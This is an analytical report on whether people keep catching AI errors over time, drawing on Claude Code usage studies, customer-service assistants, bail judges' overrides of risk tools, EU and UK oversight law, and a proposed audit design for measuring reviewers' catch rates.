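The heaviest users in the February study were unusual. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the results on February 18 had averaged about five sessions a day. These users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. If so, the auto-approval rate would rise as casual users dropped out of the data, even if nobody changed their behavior, just as an override rate falls when sceptics stop using a tool. Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but only comparing the same users' early and late sessions could rule out this alternative.

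Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which naturally need more human input. In a separate sample of Anthropic's data, covering agents that other companies had built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This suggests that people don't reserve auto-approval for easy tasks. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

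Better models can lower the rate of human intervention. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, possibly because staff had fewer mistakes to correct. In the public data, users with hundreds of sessions reached that count at a later date, on average, than users with ten sessions reached theirs. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore be a response to better software rather than to experience.

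The February study's two rates don't measure how many of the agent's errors people missed. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step by hand or had changed the requirements. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. They could be catching most of its errors if it goes wrong in 4% of turns, but only a small share if it goes wrong in 20%. Finding out which is true requires a test with known errors.

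Many corrections must also come after the agent has stopped, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and interrupt. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. A user who answers these questions may be supervising well without ever interrupting, if the agent asks about the right things.

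### Is monitoring worse than approving?

Users who approve each step don't necessarily oversee an agent better than users who let it work more independently. Someone who approves 93% of requests may be reading them carefully or may have fallen into the habit of clicking "yes", as some clinicians do with allergy alerts. A user who approves actions in advance, runs the tests and reads the finished code could easily catch more errors than one who clicks through 50 prompts. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent and benefits when people can use it with less friction, but the hospital evidence gives its argument some support.

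Monitoring works only if a mistake becomes visible while someone can still undo it. It suits software unusually well because programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, whereas a message to a customer can't be unsent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible, which suggests that users could approve those few individually and monitor the rest. The company also warns that the shift towards monitoring may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

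All these figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, and current models are considerably more capable. Users of today's agents probably see fewer obvious mistakes and supervise longer stretches of work, so the 2026 percentages may not describe them well.

### What expertise adds

Experience with a tool and knowledge of the task could affect supervision differently. The later Anthropic study focused on knowledge and used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the person's apparent expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

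People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A user can therefore reject the agent's plan while accepting nearly all of its code. A single override rate would average these two kinds of decision, so it would fall if sessions shifted from planning toward coding.

Experts delegated more actions per instruction (12, compared with five), but much of that gap arose because they brought different work. In a comparison that adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the model and the person's occupation, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top.

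Users with more expertise also got better results. Novices reached "verified success", meaning hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The experts' troubled sessions were probably also harder, since the estimated value of the work roughly doubled from the lowest expertise rating to the highest.

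Part of this relationship comes from the study's method. Claude rated people as more expert partly because they asked for the right checks and corrected the agent rather than being corrected by it. People who ask for tests also produce more of the evidence that counts as verified success. The results still fit the idea that people need to understand a task to make useful corrections, and most of the benefit came with intermediate knowledge rather than mastery. The study doesn't show whether people gain or lose that knowledge as they delegate more.

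### Customer-service workers over five months

A study of an earlier, simpler assistant gives better evidence of how the same people change over time. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company, most of them based in the Philippines. From late 2020, 1,636 of them got access to a language model that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Access raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average.

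On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions, so the override rate was 62%. Workers with more than a year in the job initially followed 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Adherence then rose in both groups. It rose faster among the senior workers, and the groups had converged by the fifth month. The third of workers who had followed the most suggestions in their first month stayed at just over 50%, while the more sceptical workers followed more over time.

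Chance would produce some of that last pattern, as it would among Zara's franchise managers, but it can't explain why adherence rose at every level of seniority and skill. The rise also appeared when Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at changes within individuals, so the departure of sceptics wasn't the main cause. There is also little sign that the suggestions had improved, since workers who joined later and started with a newer version of the model gained about as much in their first month as earlier joiners had. Unlike the clinicians in Nairobi, these workers had no coaching campaign, only three hours of training at the start. This is some of the strongest evidence that people override an assistant less as they get used to it, though it covers only five months.

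It is less certain that the workers were deferring more. The software's maker counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. A worker who had learned the assistant's usual phrases would write them unprompted, so measured adherence would rise even if the worker deferred no more than before.

The most skilled fifth of workers solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems after they got the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet highly skilled workers increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may have relied on the assistant too much, because accepting an adequate reply took less effort than writing a better one. If so, the falling override rate among the best workers was a warning sign, even though the assistant was helping their less skilled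 colleagues.

Skilled workers sometimes follow AI suggestions less often than others do. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the weakest fifth of customer-service workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%. These are averages for the study period, so the strongest workers could still have been following more suggestions as time went on.

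### What happened when the assistant went down

The American company's assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100%. These outages let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how people who had got used to the assistant worked without it. If these people had become dependent on it, their chats during outages should have taken longer than before they had the assistant.

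Customer chats were shorter during outages of the AI assistant than before workers had it. Workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during an outage, but those with three months of use were. The gains were concentrated among workers who had followed many of its suggestions early on. Those who had mostly ignored it were no faster during outages, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

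The evidence is encouraging but rough. Compared with chats from before the workers had the assistant, chats during outages were 15–25% shorter and chats with the assistant running were 10–15% shorter. People are unlikely to work faster without help, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. Workers who chose to follow many suggestions may also have been quicker learners. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the customer's problem was solved. A worker who answers quickly from memory may also still miss a wrong suggestion when the assistant comes back.

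### Less willing to delegate

Public surveys suggest that people moved away from AI during roughly the period when coding agents spread. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, surveyed a panel of Americans six times between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to an article summary from the podcast network WRKdefined, participants became less willing over ten months to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. Willingness fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed relatively stable for professional writing.

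Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen* describes how the panel measured willingness to delegate writing by asking participants how much AI help they would want, on a four-point scale, for eight personal and professional writing tasks. In the first wave, people who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike wanted more help, but people who thought it more intelligent did not.

Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last, so more than half of the panel dropped out. If the people who left were keener on AI than those who stayed, average willingness would fall without anyone changing their mind, so the decline is convincing only if it also appears among the 434 who stayed. The WRKdefined summary interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people were learning when AI deserved their trust. Showing that would require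 data on whether willingness fell most for the tasks that AI did worst.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found a similar change in a survey conducted before and after tools like ChatGPT became popular. Respondents said who should make decisions such as medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. After the boom, many fewer wanted AI to decide with a person only standing ready to intervene, although support for this arrangement rose slightly for hiring, from 17.7% to 20.1%. Experienced Claude Code users were moving towards a similar arrangement for their own work.

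### Why behavior and stated willingness can diverge

These findings concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many people who would accept AI drafting an answer about payroll software would object if it wrote a letter of condolence. The panel's willingness persisted for professional writing, the closest match to the customer-service job.

The average from a survey that gives every kind of task equal weight can also move in the opposite direction from total use. Suppose someone writes 20 work emails and two personal letters a week, and AI drafts half of each. A few months later, the person lets AI draft 12 of the emails and neither of the letters. AI's share of everything the person writes has risen from 50% to 55%, but the average of its share of emails and its share of letters has fallen from 50% to 30%.

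Refusing AI help can also lower a worker's pay, whereas a survey respondent loses nothing by refusing. Managers estimated that bonuses, typically for handling more chats and resolving more of them, made up 20–40% of the customer-service workers' total pay. A worker with reservations about AI might still accept a ready-made reply to save a minute.

Usage data and survey data also differ in how they count people who reject AI. Someone who tries Claude Code, dislikes it and stops using it disappears from Anthropic's figures, but can stay in a survey panel and lower its average. The best check is to measure both use and willingness in the same people. Ehrhardt's analysis does this by testing whether participants' earlier intentions to delegate predict how many tasks they were giving to AI by the last wave.

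## What predicts independent judgment that lasts

How much people use an AI system and how much they say they want to use it are poor predictors of whether they would catch its mistakes. A high override rate is also a poor predictor, because someone who rejects advice at random catches errors only by luck.

Lasting independent judgment means continuing to catch wrong advice over the years without overriding much correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice about German listings, calls overrides of wrong advice "corrective" and overrides of correct advice "detrimental". Raees and Papangelis cite a similar two-part definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

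Hardly any studies have used the ideal design, which is to measure a characteristic of a person or workplace in one year and the catch rate several years later. Most of the evidence comes from cross-sectional studies, which compare different people over the same period, or from experiments that last an hour or less.

### Information the tool doesn't use

People can improve on a tool if they know something relevant that it ignores. The best evidence comes from bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had used a risk tool since the mid-2000s, so it was no longer new. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant, 54% of its recommendations to detain one, and 18% of all its recommendations.

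By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, so researchers can score their overrides against those outcomes. Scoring overrides is much harder in sentencing, where Virginia's judges could be lenient with young defendants on principle.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the comparison measures how well the judge predicts misconduct rather than how strict the judge is. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again, the misconduct rate is 15%. If the algorithm had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, and only 10 of them had committed misconduct, its rate would have been 12.5%. The judge's overrides would then have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who jails more people than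 the algorithm recommends, but chooses them in order of their risk scores, would match the algorithm exactly.

Verification bias makes it hard to compare the algorithm with the judges. The judges jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done. But the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. For defendants with risk scores below a given cutoff, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate under each judge against the share of the group that the judge released. Some judges released nearly the whole group, so the researchers had to extend the line through these points only slightly to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. By repeating this for many cutoffs, they could estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release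 rate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the plausible range is wide, from about 41% to 97%. The 90% figure is more robust, since at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used best- and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants.

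The other 10% beat the algorithm, and differences between judges lasted. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Among the 54 judges with enough cases in both, the correlation between earlier and later performance was 0.64. On average, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was 0.69 points above it in the later half. This longitudinal evidence covers nearly three and a half years and is the best available that some people's overrides stay better than others'.

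The evidence on what the better judges do differently is only cross-sectional. The data were too noisy to classify individual judges confidently, so the researchers called a judge "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some high-skill judges are therefore probably worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

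High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so the difference between them probably comes from how they used facts that the algorithm ignores. Every judge received most of these facts in a written report, and judges usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They were easier on defendants with aggravating factors, such as a threat to other people, which predicted misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

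High-skill judges were also 13 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of what looks like skill at spotting the algorithm's mistakes may be skill at choosing conditions.

The trade-credit lenders' adjustments also helped mainly where the model had little information, though that randomised field experiment covered only two months of payments. In the bail study, having the information wasn't enough, because the judges who used it badly had read the same reports as the other judges.

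### Experience on the job

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's performance and years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree, a past job as a prosecutor, or how often the judge overrode the algorithm. The only significant predictor was a past job in the police. Judges who had one were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This could easily be chance, because eight independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result even if no real relationship exists.

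Stevenson and Doleac likewise found no robust link between Virginia judges' experience and how much they responded to the risk score. Both results are cross-sectional, and a modest effect could go undetected in a sample of 62 judges. Years on the bench are also a poor measure of exposure to a tool, since a judge with twenty years of experience may have used the tool for only two.

Judges seem to think that experience matters a good deal. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) interviewed judges in three places that had adopted another bail tool early. The judges who liked it most said it was useful for younger colleagues but tended to confirm decisions they had already reached in their own cases. One guessed that judges alone are right half the time, the tool 60% of the time and the two together 80%. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges with a tool usually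 did worse than the tool alone would have. The places and tools differed, but judges' confidence that they decide better with a tool is clearly not evidence that they do.

Expertise may matter more in diagnosis than in court. In the Singapore mammography study, consultants were right more often than junior residents when they disagreed with the AI. Radiologists can learn from biopsy results which of their readings were wrong, but a judge who gets little feedback may not learn much even in twenty years.

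### Answering before seeing the advice

Many researchers recommend that people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so that the advice can't influence their initial assessment of the case. All the evidence on this practice comes from short experiments, and it is less favourable than the practice's popularity suggests.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI also judged each pair and was correct on 92.5% of them. In the most relevant of their three experiments, 86 participants saw the AI's answer either alongside the photographs or only after they had given a different answer, which they could then change.

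Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also ignore more correct advice. Participants accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions when it was delayed, compared with 2.1% when it was shown from the start. Those who saw delayed advice also followed it less often when it was correct, partly because it was shown only to people who had already disagreed with it.

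These figures leave out cases in which a participant independently made the same mistake as the AI. The participant then saw no advice, and the mistake went uncorrected. Counting every AI prediction, whether or not the participant saw it, changes the results.

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 72% | 62% |
| False override rate | 6.0% | 4.3% |
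| Final decisions correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Delayed advice therefore lowered both rates, the reverse of the stated conclusion. The small gain in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Participants did tell good advice from bad, since after a disagreement they switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. But the method can only help with errors that the person wouldn't have made alone. For 26% of the AI's mistakes, participants had made the same mistake in their own first answer, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider.

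Letting people decide when to see the advice didn't help either. In another of the face-matching experiments, participants asked for it on 27% of pairs and then followed it more than people who always saw it, with no change in overall accuracy. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that when people chose whether to request AI advice on written work, 53% of the responses were near copies of the AI's text, compared with 25% when people received it without asking. People probably ask for advice when they have no good answer of their own, which makes the advice harder for them to judge.

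In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried matching the timing of AI advice to the person. Participants had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. The advice could appear before their first answer, after it, or not at all. The researchers used two puzzles with deliberately wrong advice to identify "overreliers", who tended to accept it. They then gave some overreliers a version that showed advice before the first answer when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain.

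Overreliers with this version scored 3 points above the AI's accuracy, compared with 3 points below it when advice always came first and 10 points below it when advice came at random before their answer, after it or not at all. Other participants scored 5 to 9 points above the AI whatever the timing. However, the experiment treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so this version hid the wrong advice. No real system can identify its own mistakes that reliably. The random timing often made overreliers answer first or work alone, and they did worst with it, so making people think for themselves doesn't help much if they can't or won't solve the problem.

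De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes a related limit of designs that force people to reason before accepting advice. These designs worked when people felt able to solve the problem, but otherwise people fell back on the AI, presumably in the cases where a second opinion is most valuable. De Jong also warns that people may get used to such prompts and answer them without thinking, as they do with alerts. Nobody seems to have tested this over months.

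### Workload and time pressure

The timing of advice seems to matter more when people are in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzles, in which some of the 316 participants had a countdown for each puzzle and others had no time pressure. People under time pressure accepted more wrong advice when it came before their own answer than in the other conditions. The researchers didn't find this difference among people without time pressure. A busy emergency department might gain more from delayed advice than an unhurried office, but it would also have less time for it.

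The effect of time pressure may also last after the pressure ends. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, the researchers switched the countdown on and off every five minutes. People changed their behavior when the countdown was introduced and mostly kept the new behavior after it was removed. If the same happens at work, a team that learns to use a tool during a busy winter might still take the same shortcuts in the spring. But the experiment involved only 20 minutes of puzzles, so it is weak evidence about habits at work.

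Field data on workload, such as those from the child-welfare hotline and Zara, show how often people overrode the algorithm but not how often they caught its errors. To learn how a heavy workload affects the share of errors people catch, an employer would have to vary caseloads and check what people missed.

De Jong points out that productivity targets also make it hard to keep any safeguard that slows people down. A step that adds 30 seconds to each of 100 daily decisions takes 50 minutes a day. That delay has no consequences for participants in an experiment, but a manager will notice it within a week.

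### Seeing failures and working without the tool

People who see a tool fail tend to trust it less, at least for a while, but lower trust is useful only if it makes them reject more wrong advice than correct advice.

The bail data include a rough test of how people respond to a vivid failure. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, and were back to normal by the fourth. The researchers detected no change in misconduct rates among the people judges released, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have been well targeted.

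Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and rose by 0.2 points among high-skill ones, so staying steady after bad news may be part of what makes a judge's overrides reliable. But the gap between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. The failure was also one of pretrial release in general, not necessarily of the algorithm, which may have recommended detention. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that one memorable error will keep people alert for long.

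No long-run trial seems to have tested the obvious remedy for fading skill, which is regular work without the tool. In the Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists still did some procedures without AI, so if the AI caused their decline, that unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. Neither this study nor the Norwegian one assigned people to different amounts of unaided practice, so neither can show how much would be enough.

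Taking the tool away occasionally could also change how people treat it when it returns. In the 2023 puzzle experiment, participants without time pressure accepted more wrong advice when they saw advice only sometimes than when they always saw it. The researchers call this a scarcity effect. The effect wasn't significant under time pressure.

The 2025 experiments, which all used a countdown, suggest the opposite for people who weren't overreliers. After ten minutes in which advice randomly came before their own decision, after it or not at all, they accepted about 22% of wrong recommendations in the next ten minutes, even if advice now always came first. In the second experiment, people who switched from this mixture after about six minutes to a version that nearly always showed advice first went on to accept 41%, compared with 18% for those who stayed with the mixture. Swaroop and colleagues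 suggest that people need enough time with varied advice to develop a habit of checking it. This was an exploratory analysis, and the difference between six minutes and ten is weak evidence for designing a training programme, but an employer could easily test the idea on new staff.

### Personal trait or working conditions?

If independence is a stable personal trait, people should stay independent as their circumstances change, and employers could look for it when hiring. If it comes from working conditions, the same people should become more or less independent when those conditions change.

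The puzzle experiments offer some evidence that overreliance on advice is a trait. In both experiments from 2023, people who accepted more wrong advice in the first half also did so in the second. In 2025, two test puzzles were enough to classify people as overreliers or not with 92% accuracy. But the classification was based on behaviour in the same ten minutes as the test puzzles, so it can't show that anyone would behave the same way a month later.

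Personality scores didn't consistently predict who overrelied. In the first experiment from 2025, with 147 people, overreliers reported less enjoyment of hard thinking and less openness to experience. Neither difference was significant in the second experiment, with 526 people, where overreliers instead scored as more agreeable and less neurotic. Swaroop and colleagues doubt that overreliance is a stable trait and suggest that it depends on the task, the form of the advice and how willing someone is to engage that day. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often use generative AI elsewhere relied more on its advice, but their data are cross-sectional, so frequent use could be a cause of reliance or a result of it.

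The bail judges are stronger evidence for lasting personal differences. They worked in the same court with the same tool and similar defendants, so differences in working conditions can't easily explain why some consistently made better overrides than others. But the lasting difference was in the quality of their overrides. High- and low-skill judges departed from the algorithm equally often, so the better ones were not simply more independent-minded.

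Working conditions seem to influence how often people override algorithmic advice more than personality does. In the Kentucky courts that Albright studied, a recommendation alone changed bail decisions. Immigration officers almost never overrode their tool, while Virginia's judges often did, and personality is unlikely to explain that difference.

The two claims therefore seem to be right about different things. Conditions largely determine whether people check advice and feel free to reject it, while personal skill has more to do with whether the advice they reject is wrong. An employer who gives poor judges of risk more freedom will get more overrides and probably worse decisions. If an employer punishes disagreement, even excellent judges will make few overrides, correct or mistaken. This is an inference from separate studies, since nobody has followed the same professionals through a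 change in conditions while measuring how many errors they caught.

Only the bail judges' overrides have been shown to stay accurate for years, while the lenders' adjustments have been shown to stay useful for about two months. The timing of advice, time pressure and early habits all affect judgment within a single session, but how long those effects last is unknown. De Jong cites a few longer studies. In one, whether chess players improved depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. In another, logistics experts came to trust a planning system over time although they knew it was imperfect. According to de Jong, such work has tracked trust and reliance but not whether people can still reason independently.

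## Checking whether human oversight of advisory AI still works

Hardly any research has tracked over many years how often people catch an AI's mistakes, so an organisation has to measure for itself how long its staff will keep noticing them. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom give human oversight an important role in many automated decisions, but require little measurement of it.

### What the law asks of human overseers

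Article 14, the main oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, including many that affect people's education, credit or access to public services. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

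Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from workload, training and other conditions that the employer controls. Article 26(2) requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

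These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

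Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. Regulators decided in 2017 that human involvement takes a decision outside this rule only if it is meaningful, "not a token review", so approving every score without looking doesn't count (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

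Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal. The regulator objected to a computer making such decisions on its own, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a reviewer who opens every file and agrees with nearly all of the software's recommendations.

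The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026 to allow significant automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data. The safeguards apply only when no person was meaningfully involved, so organisations still have to know what counts as meaningful involvement. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, says that a reviewer should consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

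### Whether anyone has to count overrides

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override a system, but neither it nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires an organisation to calculate an override rate or track it over time.

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, document the sample sizes they use in testing and give reviewers a manageable caseload. But organisations can't calculate an override rate from this log unless they also record how many recommendations people accepted. Under the draft guidance, they are asked only to record how a person was involved in the decision.

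In 2019 the regulator went a little further, advising that regular monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A perfect reviewer of a tool that is right 99% of the time will agree with it 99% of the time, so routine agreement alone isn't enough reason to flag someone.

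Many organisations don't meet even the basic standard. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also worked with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment software without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision making in recruitment*.

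### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking that oversight rules expect of them. In his view, requiring human oversight then makes a flawed tool look acceptable without fixing it. An agency can adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to reject, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the recommendation. Hondrich and Ruschemeier likewise warn in *Bias through Verifiability* (2023) that current law lets the makers and users of these tools shirk responsibility.

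Good evidence from some workplaces supports Green's premise. Immigration officers in New York almost never overrode their tool, and about 90% of the bail judges in one large city did worse than their tool. But clinicians who used the sepsis model TREWS seem to have dismissed about three-quarters of its false alarms. Since the quality of oversight varies so much, the natural reply to Green is that each organisation should test its own oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest such testing could be the "gold standard", though they doubt legislators will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

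Green would probably agree with much of this, having proposed that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. But testing answers only part of the objection. Reviewers might catch most of the errors made by a tool whose purpose nobody should have approved. An agency that tests its staff in private could also use a good score to make a bad tool look acceptable, which is what Green worries about.

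Test results would also be useful in court. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and that re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and details such as how quickly people approved each case. A record of how many known errors the same people caught in tests would be much stronger evidence.

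### A monitoring design

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff still catch errors can build up a monitoring system in this order:

1. Log the tool's advice, the person's own first view and the final decision.
2. Have experts audit a random sample of cases to find out whether the advice was correct.
3. Withhold the advice in some cases to measure how well people do without it.
4. Insert seeded errors where this is safe.

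The log should cover accepted advice as well as overrides. It should also record the version of the tool, what appeared on the screen, whether the person opened the advice and how long they took. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement alone doesn't show reliance, so the log also needs the person's judgment from before they saw the advice. But asking for this first judgment takes time, and in the face-matching experiment people who answered first caught fewer of the AI's errors. So it is better to ask for it in a random fraction of cases and check whether the final decisions in those cases differ from the rest.

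Auditors should judge each case without seeing the tool's advice or the reviewer's decision, because they are open to automation bias too. They also need to check recommendations that reviewers accepted, as well as those they overrode. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers override 60 of the wrong ones and 297 of the correct ones. An audit of all 357 overrides would find the 60 errors that reviewers caught but none of the 40 they missed, which are among the 9,643 accepted recommendations. If the auditors also check 1,000 of those, they can expect to find about four errors. With so few, the total number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100, so reviewers could have caught from about 38% to 85% of the tool's errors.

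Auditors also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails this test. An employer could reasonably reply that the two groups differ by only one selected candidate.

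The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can miss errors that affect small groups. It recommends checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This won't bias the estimated catch rate as long as the organisation records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

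Withholding advice, as the Nairobi clinics could do with their shadow mode, shows whether staff are losing skill. If their unaided accuracy on similar cases falls each year, they are probably becoming less able to recognise a wrong recommendation, even if the audit doesn't yet show a lower catch rate. Where withholding advice could hurt someone, the organisation can delay it instead, so that staff record a full decision and then see the advice before the decision takes effect. But staff who know that advice is coming may not try as hard, so this method could underestimate their skill.

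Some workplaces already have two people assess the same case independently, which the European Union paper recommends as a safeguard for critical decisions. Comparing the two assessments gives an estimate of the catch rate with little extra work. If one reviewer catches 40 errors and the other catches 30 of those, the second reviewer's catch rate is about 75%. The true rate will be lower if some errors are hard for everyone to catch, because neither reviewer will find those.

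### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40% between two periods. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it has happened. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

errors needed in each period = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

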